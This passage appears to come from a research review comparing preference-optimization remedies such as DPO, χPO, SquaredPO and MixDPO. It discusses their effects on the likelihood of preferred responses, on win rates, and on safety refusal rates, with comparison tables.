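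The shape of SquaredPO's implicit reward, $\beta (\log z)/z$, offers a better explanation. When a preferred response's log probability has fallen by 1, the same weight on the pair pushes it up 5.4 times as strongly as at the start. The reward also peaks at $z = e$, so making a preferred response more than 2.7 times as likely as it was under the reference doesn't lower the loss further. Dividing by $z$ also means that a small drop in the dispreferred response's log probability is enough to lower the loss. With $\beta = 0.01$, as in the experiments, and the preferred response unchanged, that log probability has to fall by about 4 to bring the loss down to 0.1, compared with about 225 under DPO. The model can therefore stop learning from a pair while it is still close to its reference.

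The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TL;DR for four passes. Preferred responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less than under DPO, and the most extreme falls disappeared. GPT-4 compared each trained model's summaries with the starting model's:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
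| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

DPO deteriorated badly with more training, while χPO deteriorated only a little. This supports the prediction that chi-squared regularization limits overoptimization, although χPO's effect on the likelihood of preferred responses was not reported.

SquaredPO's win rate held steady, but close to the 50% expected of an unchanged model, so the method may be protecting a useful improvement or may barely be changing the model. After one pass, the three methods also scored almost the same on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, with DPO marginally ahead. Stopping DPO after one pass worked as well as SquaredPO at any point. SquaredPO's settings were not tuned, so it might do better with a lower $\beta$ that let the model change more.

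### When higher likelihoods do not improve answers

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against treating the likelihood of preferred responses as a goal in itself, in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They started from Llama-3-8B after SFT and trained it on UltraFeedback with several remedies for displacement. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval 2. The adjusted win rate corrects for answer length.

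| Training | Adjusted win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73% | 10.19% |
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| DPO with SFT term | 4.25% | 8.45% |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53% | 4.04% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.56% | 7.45% |
| DPO on the 90% of pairs kept by CHES filtering | 8.13% | 13.91% |
| DPO on the 50% of pairs kept by CHES filtering | 6.16% | 11.93% |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% |

Every established remedy did worse than plain DPO. The three modified losses raised preferred likelihoods in experiments by Cho and colleagues and by Mouiche and Bahi. If they also raised them here, the higher likelihoods did not produce better answers. But the comparison may favour DPO, because the DPO results come from a publicly released model whose developers had chosen the settings, while the remedies may have needed more tuning.

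Filtering by CHES score had a drawback here that it did not have on SORRY-Bench. The safety dataset consisted mostly of near-duplicate refusals, whereas UltraFeedback covers many kinds of request, and its similar pairs may still contain useful information about quality. The result fits Razin and colleagues' suggestion that displacement is often benign in general instruction training. Scoring UltraFeedback for filtering also took 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with about 40 minutes for training on the full dataset.

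MixDPO, Pang and colleagues' method, keeps the difficult pairs that other researchers often discard. UltraFeedback rates each response, and they call a pair difficult if its two ratings differ by less than 0.5. The method sorts the pairs by this difference and runs DPO on the easy ones, starting with those whose ratings differ most. It then switches to SFT on the preferred responses from the 7,387 difficult pairs. The model still learns from those responses but is not trained against the similarly rated alternatives.

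Using SFT on the difficult pairs gave a better adjusted win rate than discarding them. But raising the threshold to 1.5, which sent about half the pairs to SFT, reduced the adjusted win rate to 3.80%, and SFT on all the preferred responses, without any DPO, reduced it to 0.27%. UltraFeedback's preferred responses therefore seem to be poor demonstrations for this model, which may also explain the weak result for DPO with an SFT term. MixDPO's advantage did not extend to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, where it scored 16.6% against DPO's 20.4%.

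These results are compatible with the embedding account, because responses with similar ratings are not necessarily similar texts. Pang and colleagues found that the two responses in a pair tended to be further apart in a separate model's embeddings when their ratings were closer. When they used embedding distance to decide which pairs were difficult, MixDPO's adjusted win rate was 8.75%, slightly below DPO's. The large gain came from treating closely rated pairs differently, and the experiments did not measure whether it was related to displacement.

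### What the tests have measured

The next table compares the remedies on the outcomes relevant to the two failures. "Not measured" means that no experiment described here measured the outcome.

| Remedy | Preferred likelihood | Unseen responses | Safety outcome | Model sizes (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHES filtering | Rises on the lowest-scoring pairs | More refusals in newly sampled answers | Refusal rate rises | 1 to 8 billion |
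| SFT term | Rises | Suppressed in a four-response task | No drop in refusals, but a smaller rise than with filtering | 0.5 to 8 billion |
| DPO-Positive | Rises | Some gain in a four-response task | Not measured | 0.5 to 8 billion |
| Bounded-DPO | Rises | Suppressed in a four-response task | Not measured | 0.5 to 7 billion |
| DPO-Shift | Falls slightly less than under DPO | Unrelated responses fall almost as far as under DPO | Not measured | 0.4 to 7 billion |
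| Gradient gating | Rises | Unrelated responses fall much less than under DPO | Not measured | 0.4 to 7 billion |
| χPO | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 8 billion |
| SquaredPO | Falls less than under DPO | Not measured | Not measured | 0.5 to 8 billion |
| MixDPO | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 7 to 8 billion |

The evidence in the unseen-response column is the weakest. The four-response task is far simpler than language, and Mouiche and Bahi measure only a chosen set of unrelated texts, so they can miss a harmful response outside that set that gains probability.

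Running Bounded-DPO and gradient gating on the unfiltered SORRY-Bench pairs would fill the most important gap in the safety column. DPO is known to fail on those pairs, and neither method adds an SFT term that could teach refusals by imitation. If refusal rates held steady, the downward push on rejected responses would be the likely cause of DPO's original drop. If refusal rates still fell while the preferred refusals stayed likely, protecting the responses in the dataset would not be enough to keep a model safe.
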